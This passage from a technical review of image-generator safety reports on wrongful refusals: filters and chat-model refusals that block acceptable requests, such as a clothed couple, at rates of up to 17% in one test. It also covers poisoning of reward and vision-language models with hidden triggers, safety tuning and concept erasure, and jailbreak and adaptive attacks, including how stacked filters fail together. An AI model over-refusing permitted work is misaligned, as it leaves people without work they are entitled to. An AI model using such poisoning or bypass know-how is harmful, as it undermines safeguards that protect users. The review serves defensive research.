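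The researchers also tried to find the poisoned pairs before training, using six statistical detectors. Some looked for pictures or pairs with unusual embeddings, and others for winning pictures that a clean reward model scored surprisingly low. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest pairs, the best detector found 23.8% of the poisoned ones. In a dataset with 44,900 honest pairs and 900 poisoned ones, it would discard about 2,245 honest pairs and leave almost 690 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would fall only from 2% to about 1.6%. In a test with openly labelled poison, a share of 1.5% was enough to give the reward model its largest bias towards strawberries.

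Even the best detector may have succeeded partly by detecting the image generator rather than the poisoning, because the poisoned pictures it examined came from one generator and the clean ones came from 18.

Duan and colleagues considered two other defences but did not test them. Robust training methods reduce the influence of noisy labels, but most assume that the errors are random rather than deliberate. Concept erasure removes a named concept from a finished model, so the developer must already know what the attacker planted, and erasing strawberries altogether would prevent users from generating pictures of them.

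### What other checks could catch

Records of where each pair came from could reveal a contributor who supplied hundreds of pairs on one subject, and capping each contributor's share would limit the damage any one person could do. Neither helps much if the attacker uses many accounts. Separating the tasks would help more. Rando and Tramèr (2023) suggest in a footnote to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that one person could write the prompt and another rank the responses. For images, a developer could also generate every picture itself, which would block attacks that require submitting doctored pictures, though an annotator could still do harm by giving false labels.

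A held-out audit, which tests the model on examples kept out of training, is likely to miss the poison if those examples are chosen at random. Rando and Tramèr's reward model for text scored 73.1% on ordinary test pairs when trained on clean data and 74.1% when 10% of its training data was poisoned. The poisoned model's accuracy fell to 27.2% only when they added the secret trigger to the test prompts.

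BadReward's triggers should be easier to find because they are everyday words. A developer could generate 20 pictures for each of several thousand common words, before and after tuning, and use a vision-language model to list what appears in them. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, eyeglasses would appear in one or two of the 20 pictures for "old" before tuning and in about 18 after. The developer would not need to guess the trigger in advance, but the audit would miss triggers that are rare phrases or combinations of words.

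Developers can also compare a reward model with an independent one trained on data from another source. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned a language model so that it would praise or criticise a chosen company or group. A clean reward model seldom picked the poisoned responses until they were the majority, and the team recommends a trusted source for reward data, or at least separate sources for each stage of training. For images, a developer could have two reward models score pairs that differ in one attribute. The unpoisoned ImageReward scored the image with eyeglasses higher in 54% of such pairs and the poisoned version did so in 89%, a gap that would be easy to notice. This looks more promising than using a clean reward model to filter the training pairs, which detected at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate in tests by Duan and colleagues. But the comparison fails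 if both models were trained on data from the same poisoned source.

### How realistic the attack is

Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the annotation workforce, a premise they say they could not verify. Such access might not let the attacker add doctored pictures. Pick-a-Pic's visitors, for example, could influence the labels but could not upload pictures. An attack with doctored pictures is more plausible against a project that accepts outside pictures, or a public dataset whose origin nobody has checked, than against most of the datasets in the section on ImageReward.

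Results from language models suggest that poisoning a small share of the data often isn't enough to change a model's behaviour. Rando and Tramèr's attack reversed a reward model's judgement in most cases with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, but the behaviour survived reinforcement learning only when at least 5% was poisoned. They consider poisoning that much probably impractical. An attack limited to a single topic worked at 3%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs used to tune two language models with DPO. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but one produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in only 30% of tests and the other in only 7%.

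BadReward may need less poisoned data than Rando and Tramèr's attack because it attempts a smaller change. Rando and Tramèr wanted a language model to answer any harmful request, whereas BadReward only makes an image model draw things it already draws, such as eyeglasses and strawberries, more often. Baumgärtner and colleagues also attempted a small change, and succeeded in 18 of 24 cases with 1% to 5% of the preference data poisoned.

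Many developers now have vision-language models judge some or all of their preference pairs. BadReward's second attacker would have to get a program rather than a person to choose the doctored picture. Duan and colleagues did not test this. The judge could also be attacked. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned the preference data of vision-language models by making barely visible changes to pictures, leaving all the text and labels correct. With 2% of the data poisoned, a small Qwen3-VL model described red traffic lights as green in 98% of tests. Compressing the pictures before training weakened the attack considerably on one of three tasks but not reliably on the other two.

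The same study also gives some reason to doubt that BadReward's success rates would carry over to newer reward models. An older method from the same family as BadReward's succeeded in only 2% to 13% of Jian and Yang's tests. Duan and colleagues attacked reward models built on CLIP and BLIP, while newer ones such as HPSv3 are built on vision-language models. The comparison is indirect, because Jian and Yang's models wrote answers rather than scoring pictures.

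## Safety tuning and its cost in prompt following

Safety tuning changes an image model's weights to stop it from drawing certain content, such as nudity, whatever the prompt. Most studies have tested it on Stable Diffusion.

Safety tuning takes far less computation than removing the unwanted pictures from the training data and retraining the model. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts. A nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

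### Erasing a concept from the denoiser

Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. It aims to make each picture less likely the better it fits the concept:

new probability ∝ old probability / (fit with the concept)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. If two pictures were equally likely before erasure and one fits "nudity" nine times as well as the other, erasure with η = 1 should make it one-ninth as likely as the other.

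For the denoiser, this aim becomes a target for the predicted noise:

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

loss = (tuned model's prediction for the concept − target)²

This target is the guidance formula from the first section with a negative weight, so the model learns the reverse of guidance. Each update works as follows:

1. The model being tuned partly denoises a picture for the concept, for example "Van Gogh".
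2. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with no prompt.
3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. It adjusts the tuned model's weights so that its own prediction for "Van Gogh" moves towards the target.

Suppose the unconditional prediction for one number in the grid is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.5. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the tuned model learns this exactly and its unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, guidance with a weight of 7.5 gives −2.05 instead of the original 2.45. The concept's name now steers the picture away from the concept. With η = 0, the model would learn to ignore the name.

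The side effects depend on which weights the training changes. The prompt enters the model through cross-attention, so changing only those weights mostly affects prompts that name the erased concept, which suits an artist's style. Nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues erased it by changing the other weights instead. When they did the same for Van Gogh, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. *CRCE* (2025) traces such damage to ESD's loss, which covers only the erased concept.

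Several later methods calculate new weights directly. Unified concept editing (UCE) solves for cross-attention weights that give the unwanted word nearly the same keys and values as a harmless one. Mass concept erasure (MACE) combines such an edit with further training and can remove dozens of concepts. RECE edits the weights, calculates an embedding that would still bring the concept back, erases that too, and repeats the process. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses three rounds of this embedding search.

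### Redirecting prompts in the text encoder

Another approach changes the embeddings the denoiser receives rather than the denoiser itself. Safe-CLIP trains the text encoder to map an unsafe prompt to the embedding of a safe counterpart. Its successor, SafeR-CLIP, uses a safe prompt whose embedding is already close to the unsafe prompt's, so the encoder has to change less.

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety*, instead move unsafe prompts as far as they can. Their method, DES, uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, the program finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, subtracts the direction of the word "nudity" and uses the result as the new target. Training then minimises

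loss = 0.3 × safe loss + 0.7 × (unsafe loss + neutralising loss)

The unsafe loss moves unsafe prompts towards their targets. The neutralising loss moves the embedding of "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt, so an attacker who extracts it gains nothing useful. The safe loss keeps each safe prompt close to its original embedding. Training takes about 90 seconds, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

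A nudity detector found 851 body parts in the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for risky prompts. ESD reduced that number to 105 and DES reduced it to 16, most of which were feet, bellies and armpits.

### Adversarial training and preference tuning

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2024) reports that early safety tuning worked fairly well on prompts with explicit words and less well on prompts that avoided them. Adversarial training addresses this by training the model against attacks. AdvUnlearn starts from ESD's objective, searches for prompts that still bring back the erased concept, and trains the model to resist them. An added penalty discourages changes to a set of concepts the model should keep. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn's developers tried changing different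 parts of the model and found that changing the text encoder gave the most robustness against attacks. STEREO first collects strong adversarial prompts, then uses all of them to erase the concept.

AlignGuard uses preference pairs, as Diffusion-DPO does, with a safe picture as the winner and a harmful one as the loser. The developer can directly control what replaces the harmful picture, but needs pairs for every kind of content to suppress.

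### What the usual tests missed

Developers of these methods want to show that harmless prompts still work. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests used for this on twelve earlier methods. All twelve were evaluated with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), CLIPScore or both, neither of which checks counts, attributes or relations. One was also evaluated in a human study.

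The team therefore tested the methods with TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions about each picture. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 4,081 harmless prompts, and a Qwen3 model answered 25,829 questions about them. They also ran four of GenEval's six tasks, leaving out the two that the untuned model already failed almost completely.

The last column of the table gives the average attack success rate over five sets of prompts. Four sets come from the attack methods MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, and the fifth contains ordinary sexual prompts. An attempt counted as successful if the nudity detector NudeNet flagged the picture. SAGE is the team's own method.

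| Model | TIFA | TIFA, counting | GenEval (four tasks) | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 76.3 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| DES | 71.6 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 61.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
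| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 55.5 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 56.6 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES lowers the model's TIFA score by 4.7 points, though it appears almost harmless on older measures. Its FID is better than the untuned model's, and its CLIPScore is only one point lower. Yousaf and colleagues report the TIFA loss as a 6.2% drop, which is relative to the untuned score of 76.3. Their 13.0% drop on food questions is instead in points, from 84.1 to 71.1.

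Each prompt has an average of 6.3 questions, so DES causes one extra wrong answer in about every three or four pictures, and AdvUnlearn causes almost one per picture. With AdvUnlearn, a prompt for three yellow birds on a red fence is noticeably more likely to produce the wrong number of birds, even though it has nothing to do with nudity.

CLIPScore was less misleading than the paper's title suggests, since it ranks the nine models in the table in the same order as TIFA. But its scores fall in such a narrow range that a one-point drop looks negligible. It also doesn't show where the damage occurs. For DES, it stayed close to 0.30 (on a scale of 0 to 1) in every category, including food. FID was more misleading because it rated DES above the untuned model.

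Results also vary among the structured tests. Counting scores fall on TIFA, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. On TIFA, AdvUnlearn loses 19.1 points and STEREO only 1.7, while on GenEval, AdvUnlearn loses 9.7 points and STEREO 16.0. On T2I-CompBench++, as on TIFA, AdvUnlearn has the larger drop, from 0.45 to 0.21, compared with a drop to 0.38 for STEREO.

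*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) had already examined how erasing one concept degrades others. Yousaf and colleagues add a comparison of many methods on ordinary prompt following and a proposed cause.

### How embeddings lose their differences

When only the text encoder changes, any new error in a harmless picture must come from the embeddings. Yousaf and colleagues found that safety tuning packs the embeddings of harmless prompts more closely together. They measure this with the spread, S. After scaling every embedding to length one, they calculate

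S = average of (distance between an embedding and the mean embedding)²

The spread ratio is the tuned encoder's S divided by the original encoder's. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the original encoder gave (1, 0) for "three dogs" and (0, 1) for "three cats". The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from it is 0.5 for both prompts, so S = 0.5. If tuning moves "three cats" to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves "three dogs" where it was, the mean becomes (0.8, 0.4) and S falls to 0.2, so the spread ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

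The denoiser learned to respond to the original distances between prompt embeddings. If the embeddings for dogs and cats move closer together, its predictions for the two prompts probably become more alike, and guidance has a smaller difference to amplify. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, which also did worse on TIFA.

Tuning also changes which prompts lie close to each other. To measure this, the team lists each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after tuning, then divides the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If "three golden retrievers" keeps four of its five neighbours and gains a prompt about a cat, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If it keeps three and gains two, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

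Yousaf and colleagues compared both measures with the drop in DES's score in each of TIFA's 11 categories. The drop had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with the overlap, so scores fell more in categories whose embeddings changed more. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest drop. Scores on questions about spatial relations fell by only 1.2 points, and the embeddings of those prompts kept more of their neighbours.

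These correlations are strong, but they rest on only 11 points. By a standard calculation, the plausible range is about −0.54 to −0.96 for the first and −0.65 to −0.97 for the second. In so small a sample, an extreme category such as food can also strongly affect the result. The link is therefore probably real, but its strength is uncertain. The correlations also do not establish that contraction causes the errors. Tuning may disturb some embeddings in many ways at once, and the smaller spread may be just one of those changes.

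Some of the team's other results show that contraction can't be the whole explanation. MACE leaves the text encoder, and therefore the embeddings, unchanged, yet its TIFA score is 13.7 points below the untuned model's. DES and AdvUnlearn have almost the same average overlap, 0.52 and 0.50, but their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points.

### SAGE

Structure-aware geometric regularisation (SAGE) adds two terms to DES's loss. The first, max(0, original S − tuned S), penalises the encoder if the spread, S, shrinks but not if it grows.

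SAGE's second term preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. DES's safe loss holds each safe prompt near its old position separately, so two similar prompts can each move slightly in opposite directions and end up much less alike. For each prompt, SAGE takes the 15 most similar prompts according to the original encoder and trains the tuned encoder to keep the same pattern of similarities.

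Restoring the old pattern can also restore some unsafe associations. To prevent this, SAGE adds the "nudity" direction to the tuned embeddings before comparing them. In a smaller test, removing this step raised Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 2.8% to 14.0% and the average over the five sets from 1.1% to 4.3%.

The finished SAGE model scores 75.4 on TIFA, 0.9 points below the untuned model, and the average attack success rate falls from 67.6% to 1.2%. AdvUnlearn's rate is slightly lower at 0.4%, but much of that difference comes from three of Ring-A-Bell's 107 prompts, and AdvUnlearn's TIFA score is 12.3 points lower. On 100 longer prompts, which averaged 66 words, GPT-4o scored SAGE's pictures at 53.0, compared with 56.1 for the untuned model, 44.5 for DES and 34.0 for AdvUnlearn.

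Adding the terms to DES separately gives better evidence about the cause than the correlations do, because the team changed the embeddings deliberately:

| Terms added to DES | TIFA | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Spread | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| Neighbourhoods | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Each term alone recovers most of the loss, and the neighbourhood term recovers nearly all of it. Adding the spread term to the neighbourhood term lowers the TIFA score slightly but improves safety. The shape of the embedding space therefore seems to matter, with neighbourhoods perhaps mattering more than spread. A version of DES with a heavier safe loss would have been a useful control, since anything that keeps the encoder closer to the original might help.

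The exact attack figures are less reliable than they look. In the smaller test, the average success rate was 1.1% with the 15 nearest neighbours, 3.3% with 20 and 1.4% with 50, an irregular pattern that looks like chance. The team also chose 15 because it did best against the same kinds of attack that they used in the main test.

### Newer models and wider bans

SAGE's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its TIFA score fell 3.4 points, from 79.1 to 75.7, and attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time overall and 30.8% of the time with Ring-A-Bell. AlignGuard had a similar TIFA score, 75.9, but attacks against it succeeded 36.5% of the time. The loss in prompt following from safety tuning can therefore differ a good deal even between two versions of the same model.

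Both versions date from 2022. Ahn and Jung applied DES to the newer FLUX.1 by tuning each of its text encoders separately, which cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 9%. They evaluated harmless images only with FID and CLIPScore, so the effect on counts and attributes in FLUX.1 is unknown. Methods that change the denoiser need more adaptation. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) develop erasure for flow-matching models. *FlowErase-OPD* includes a version of ESD's loss that uses velocities instead of noise.

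Banning more kinds of content appears to reduce image quality and prompt following further. When Ahn and Jung extended DES from nudity to violence, hate, self-harm and other themes, FID worsened from 15.44 to 19.10 and CLIPScore fell from 25.5 to 24.9. SAGE's CLIPScore fell from 26.4 for nudity alone to 24.9 for the wider set. In the table above, models with a CLIPScore of about 25 have TIFA scores around 70. If that relation holds here, the wider version of SAGE would lose roughly six TIFA points rather than one, but Yousaf and colleagues report TIFA only for the nudity-only version.

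### Attacks that adapt to the tuned model

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were out of date, since many tests reuse prompts prepared for another model. An adaptive test gives the attacker full access to the tuned model and time to look for prompts that work on it.

Ahn and Jung ran several such tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most successful attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, worked 95.8% of the time on the untuned model, 60.6% on ESD, 19.7% on AdvUnlearn and 18.3% on DES. DES had reduced the average success rate of prepared prompts to 0.5%, so testing a defence only on prepared prompts can greatly understate how often it fails against an attacker who studies it.

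Yousaf and colleagues tested SAGE with a different adaptive attack, U3-Attack, which succeeded 1.3% to 2.3% of the time, depending on which of three classifiers judged the images. Against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded 2.6% to 6.8% of the time. These are good results, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success against DES is a reason for caution because SAGE is built on DES.

### When harmless training brings a concept back

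Developers and users often train a finished model further, for example to improve its portraits. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects erased concepts. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the models on harmless pictures of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows, for four of the methods, how often the models produced the erased content before and after this training. For unsafe content, a classifier judged pictures made from prompts about self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

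| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

ESD and EraseDiff lost nearly all their effect on objects, even though nobody had tried to undo it. MACE kept more of its effect, and UCE's hardly changed, but UCE had done little to suppress unsafe content. Sometimes the erased concept appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, a model from which cars had been erased generated one when prompted for an aeroplane.

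The likely reason is that erasure breaks the link between a word and a picture without removing what the network learned about the picture. Many concepts share the same weights, so training on one celebrity's face can restore another's that was erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved, for a simplified, linear model, that some of the erased concept returns if the changes made by later training overlap at all with the directions that erasure suppressed.

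The developer may not notice that further training has weakened a model's safety tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, points out that harmless training usually improves a model at its new task, which people tend to take as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. A company that runs its own image service can repeat its safety tests after every update and redo the safety tuning if necessary.

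### The limit for open weights

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent ESD even if they had the model's weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) contradicts this by showing that a small amount of further training can restore erased objects in high quality, in models treated with either ESD or UCE. UCE did not survive training aimed at the erased concept, although it had survived training on unrelated pictures in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests.

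*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured how quickly retraining restores Van Gogh's style after it has been erased. After 100 short training steps on pictures in that style, a detector judged the style absent from at most 18.5% of the pictures made by models treated with ESD, UCE and two other methods. For the paper's own method, the share fell from 99% to 0%. For AdvUnlearn it fell only from 92% to 72.5%, probably because AdvUnlearn had changed the text encoder and the retraining changed only the denoiser. This helps against retraining of the denoiser, but someone with the weights can train any part of the model. The paper presents easy restoration as potentially useful, since the reasons for erasing a concept may change.

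A developer who publishes the weights also can't require anyone to use the safer version. The untuned versions of Stable Diffusion have been public since 2022, so a user who wants the erased content doesn't need to attack a tuned copy. For open models, safety tuning mainly benefits people who don't want that content, such as a teacher whose harmless prompt might otherwise produce a nude. But it also makes the model more likely to get counts and colours wrong in the images those people ask for.

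## Safety filters around deployed image generators

Safety tuning builds content limits into an image model's weights, but makes the model somewhat worse at following prompts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also use safety filters, which are separate checks on the prompt or the finished picture that can block a request. Filters don't change the weights, so they don't affect the model's ability to follow prompts, but they can miss forbidden pictures and block harmless ones.

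### A request on its way through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks around one widely used image generator. The company's first image generator built into ChatGPT's own language model was autoregressive and not a diffusion model, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). That matters little here, because the filters work on prompts and pictures and could surround a diffusion model in the same way. A request passes through six stages:

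1. Account rules determine who can use the product. In 2025 OpenAI barred children under 13 and set stricter limits for users it believed were under 18. It also suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.
2. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
3. Another model, the safety reasoning model, checks the prompt together with any uploaded pictures. An ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can add up to a harmful edit, so separate checks could miss it.
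4. The image model draws the picture.
5. The safety reasoning model checks the finished picture. If it finds a breach, the user receives no picture.
6. The system marks the picture as AI-generated.

A language model can also change a request instead of refusing it. The previous version, Images 2.0, has a thinking mode that reasons and uses tools before it generates an image. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into acceptable ones.

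In the final stage, OpenAI adds metadata to the image file that records where the picture came from, using an industry standard called C2PA. A screenshot loses this metadata, so OpenAI also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to the picture itself. Both marks can help people identify a picture after it has spread, but they don't prevent harm.

Image generators that follow prompts better can produce harmful content that these filters didn't previously need to catch. Images 2.0, for example, can fill a page with small, legible text, which lets it draw usable written instructions. A bioweapons expert who examined some of its pictures judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice do harm. OpenAI therefore applied a special biological policy to every input and output. It later tested Images 2.5 and found it below the company's threshold for high biological risk,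 but kept the extra checks as a precaution.

### How much two checks caught

Developers test these systems by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make them misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for Nano Banana 2, reports red teaming and other safety evaluations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check.

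OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. To measure each check separately, it let the model generate the pictures and recorded which ones each check would have blocked. A language model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it broke OpenAI's policies. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough.

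| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| The same, as a share of all pictures drawn | 0.87% | 0.84% |

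The checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode, most likely because thinking mode had already made the obvious requests harmless and the remaining forbidden pictures were harder to recognise. Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures, so the share of all pictures that were forbidden and got past the checks was almost the same in both modes. A filter's catch rate can therefore fall because the image model has become safer.

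In this test, the two checks failed largely independently of each other. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the failures were independent, both checks would miss 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9%, which is about 20 pictures; they missed 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 pictures, and both checks missed 58. A prompt written to deceive the filters could make them fail together much more often.

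### Why several filters can fail together

Suppose a system has two prompt filters, which miss 10% and 20% of forbidden requests, and an image filter, which misses 5%. If the filters fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of forbidden requests. But an attacker who finds wording that neither prompt filter recognises has only the image filter left to pass, and succeeds 5% of the time, 50 times the rate calculated above.

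Filters are more likely to fail together if developers train them on similar examples or build them on the same model. In Images 2.5, the same safety reasoning model checks both the inputs and the finished picture. Improving that model helps at both stages, but an error in how it interprets the policy could also affect both.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

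1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Account rules help by limiting the number of attempts. If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to 18%, although the attacker may open another account.

Real attempts to get past a filter are rarely independent. At one extreme, 2% of forbidden requests might always succeed and the other 98% always fail. The average success rate would still be 2% per attempt, but repeating one request 100 times would not improve its chances. Real attacks usually fall between this extreme and full independence, because attackers can change the wording and the random starting noise makes every picture different.

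Even a tiny failure rate matters for a large service. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million of these were a forbidden image that the filters missed, 4,000 would get through each week. The actual number can't be calculated from OpenAI's test results, because its test prompts were much more likely than ordinary prompts to produce forbidden images.

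### Harmless requests that the filters block

Most users never ask for anything forbidden, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many legitimate requests. If 1,000 out of a million prompts violate the rules, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000 stops 9,990 legitimate prompts. If it also catches 90% of the violations, it blocks 900 of them, so only about 8% of all blocked prompts are violations.

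Adding filters reduces misses but increases false alarms. If three filters each independently block 1% of legitimate prompts, together they would block almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 out of every million.

OpenAI measured this trade-off for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. It first tested the system with only its prompt and image filters, then let the chat model refuse requests as well. The table shows how often the system produced unsafe outputs and how often it refused acceptable requests.

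| Source of the test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red teamers' prompts, refusals by the chat model cut unsafe outputs by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. Red teamers test the limits of what a system allows, so their acceptable prompts often resemble forbidden ones. The realistic scenarios better represent ordinary use, and on those the chat model made little difference to either rate.

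At OpenAI's current scale, a rate of 0.7% would still mean about 28 million wrongly refused requests a week, assuming each of the 4 billion weekly images came from one acceptable request. The real figure may be much lower because the realistic scenarios came from sensitive categories such as violence and sexual content, and OpenAI has changed its filters since 2025.

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report how often forbidden pictures got through, but not how often the system refused harmless requests. The second rate matters because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

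Developers sometimes accept false alarms deliberately. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it did not allow users to edit photographs of children, so a classifier checked whether each uploaded picture showed a child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children. It also gave that label to about 270 other images, so only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children were labelled correctly. OpenAI had set it to treat unclear cases as children. This presumably prevented some young-looking adults from editing their own photographs, but a more lenient setting would have allowed more edits to photographs of children.

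Older public filters can have a much worse balance. Q16, one of the filters in the BadReward tests, wrongly rejected 44% of the pictures without blood. Users also complain about current products. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one person objected that the filters had flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Such complaints show that wrongful blocks happen but not how often, because people seldom post about requests that worked.

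### What attackers know and what they want

Security researchers classify prompt attacks partly by what the attacker knows about the system. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and design, as anyone does with an open model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send requests and look at the results, as is usual with a closed product. In a grey-box attack, the attacker can also see the partly denoised images but not the weights.

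An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how a change in the prompt would affect the result, instead of guessing. The attacker can also work on a private computer, where no company can see the failed attempts. A black-box attacker has to send every attempt to the developer, who may notice the pattern and close the account. In the tests of DES in the previous section, the strongest attack with full access to the tuned model succeeded far more often than prompts prepared for other models.

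Many attacks try to breach content limits, and these are usually called jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues surveyed work on attacks and defences up to June 2024 and found that most attack methods changed the prompt so conspicuously that a defender could easily detect them. Newer attacks may be harder to spot.

Other attacks, such as TEOI, published in 2025, try to make the picture depart from the prompt. The three earlier methods that Zhang and colleagues describe show that small changes to a prompt can alter the subject of the picture. The result may be harmless, such as a dog where the user asked for a cat, so a filter for forbidden content isn't designed to block it. A person would usually notice the mistake and try again, so the attack is more of a problem for a business that generates thousands of pictures automatically and checks few of them.

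Defences against this second aim have to improve how well the model follows prompts. Zhang and colleagues found much research on prompts with several objects and attributes, but little on making models robust to small errors in spelling or grammar. Running a spelling corrector before the image model might help with accidental errors, but it could also change an unusual name that the user intended.

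### Why developers and outsiders report different rates

OpenAI tested Images 2.5, which has two image models called Sunburst and Flare, with another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The system showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. Images 2.0 did so for 1.64% of the same prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the new version lets fewer forbidden pictures through.

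The figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.87% that OpenAI reported for its standard mode in April. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI chose different prompts, though it may also have changed the filters or the way it judged the pictures. Since two of OpenAI's own tests can differ this much, a larger gap between a company's test and an outsider's is not surprising.

An overall rate also depends on the mix of subjects. Here are the results for Sunburst in four of OpenAI's categories:

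| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Safety depended almost entirely on blocking for sexual content, while for political content the system usually generated an acceptable image. Testing only prompts about wrongdoing would give a rate more than five times as high as testing only sexual prompts.

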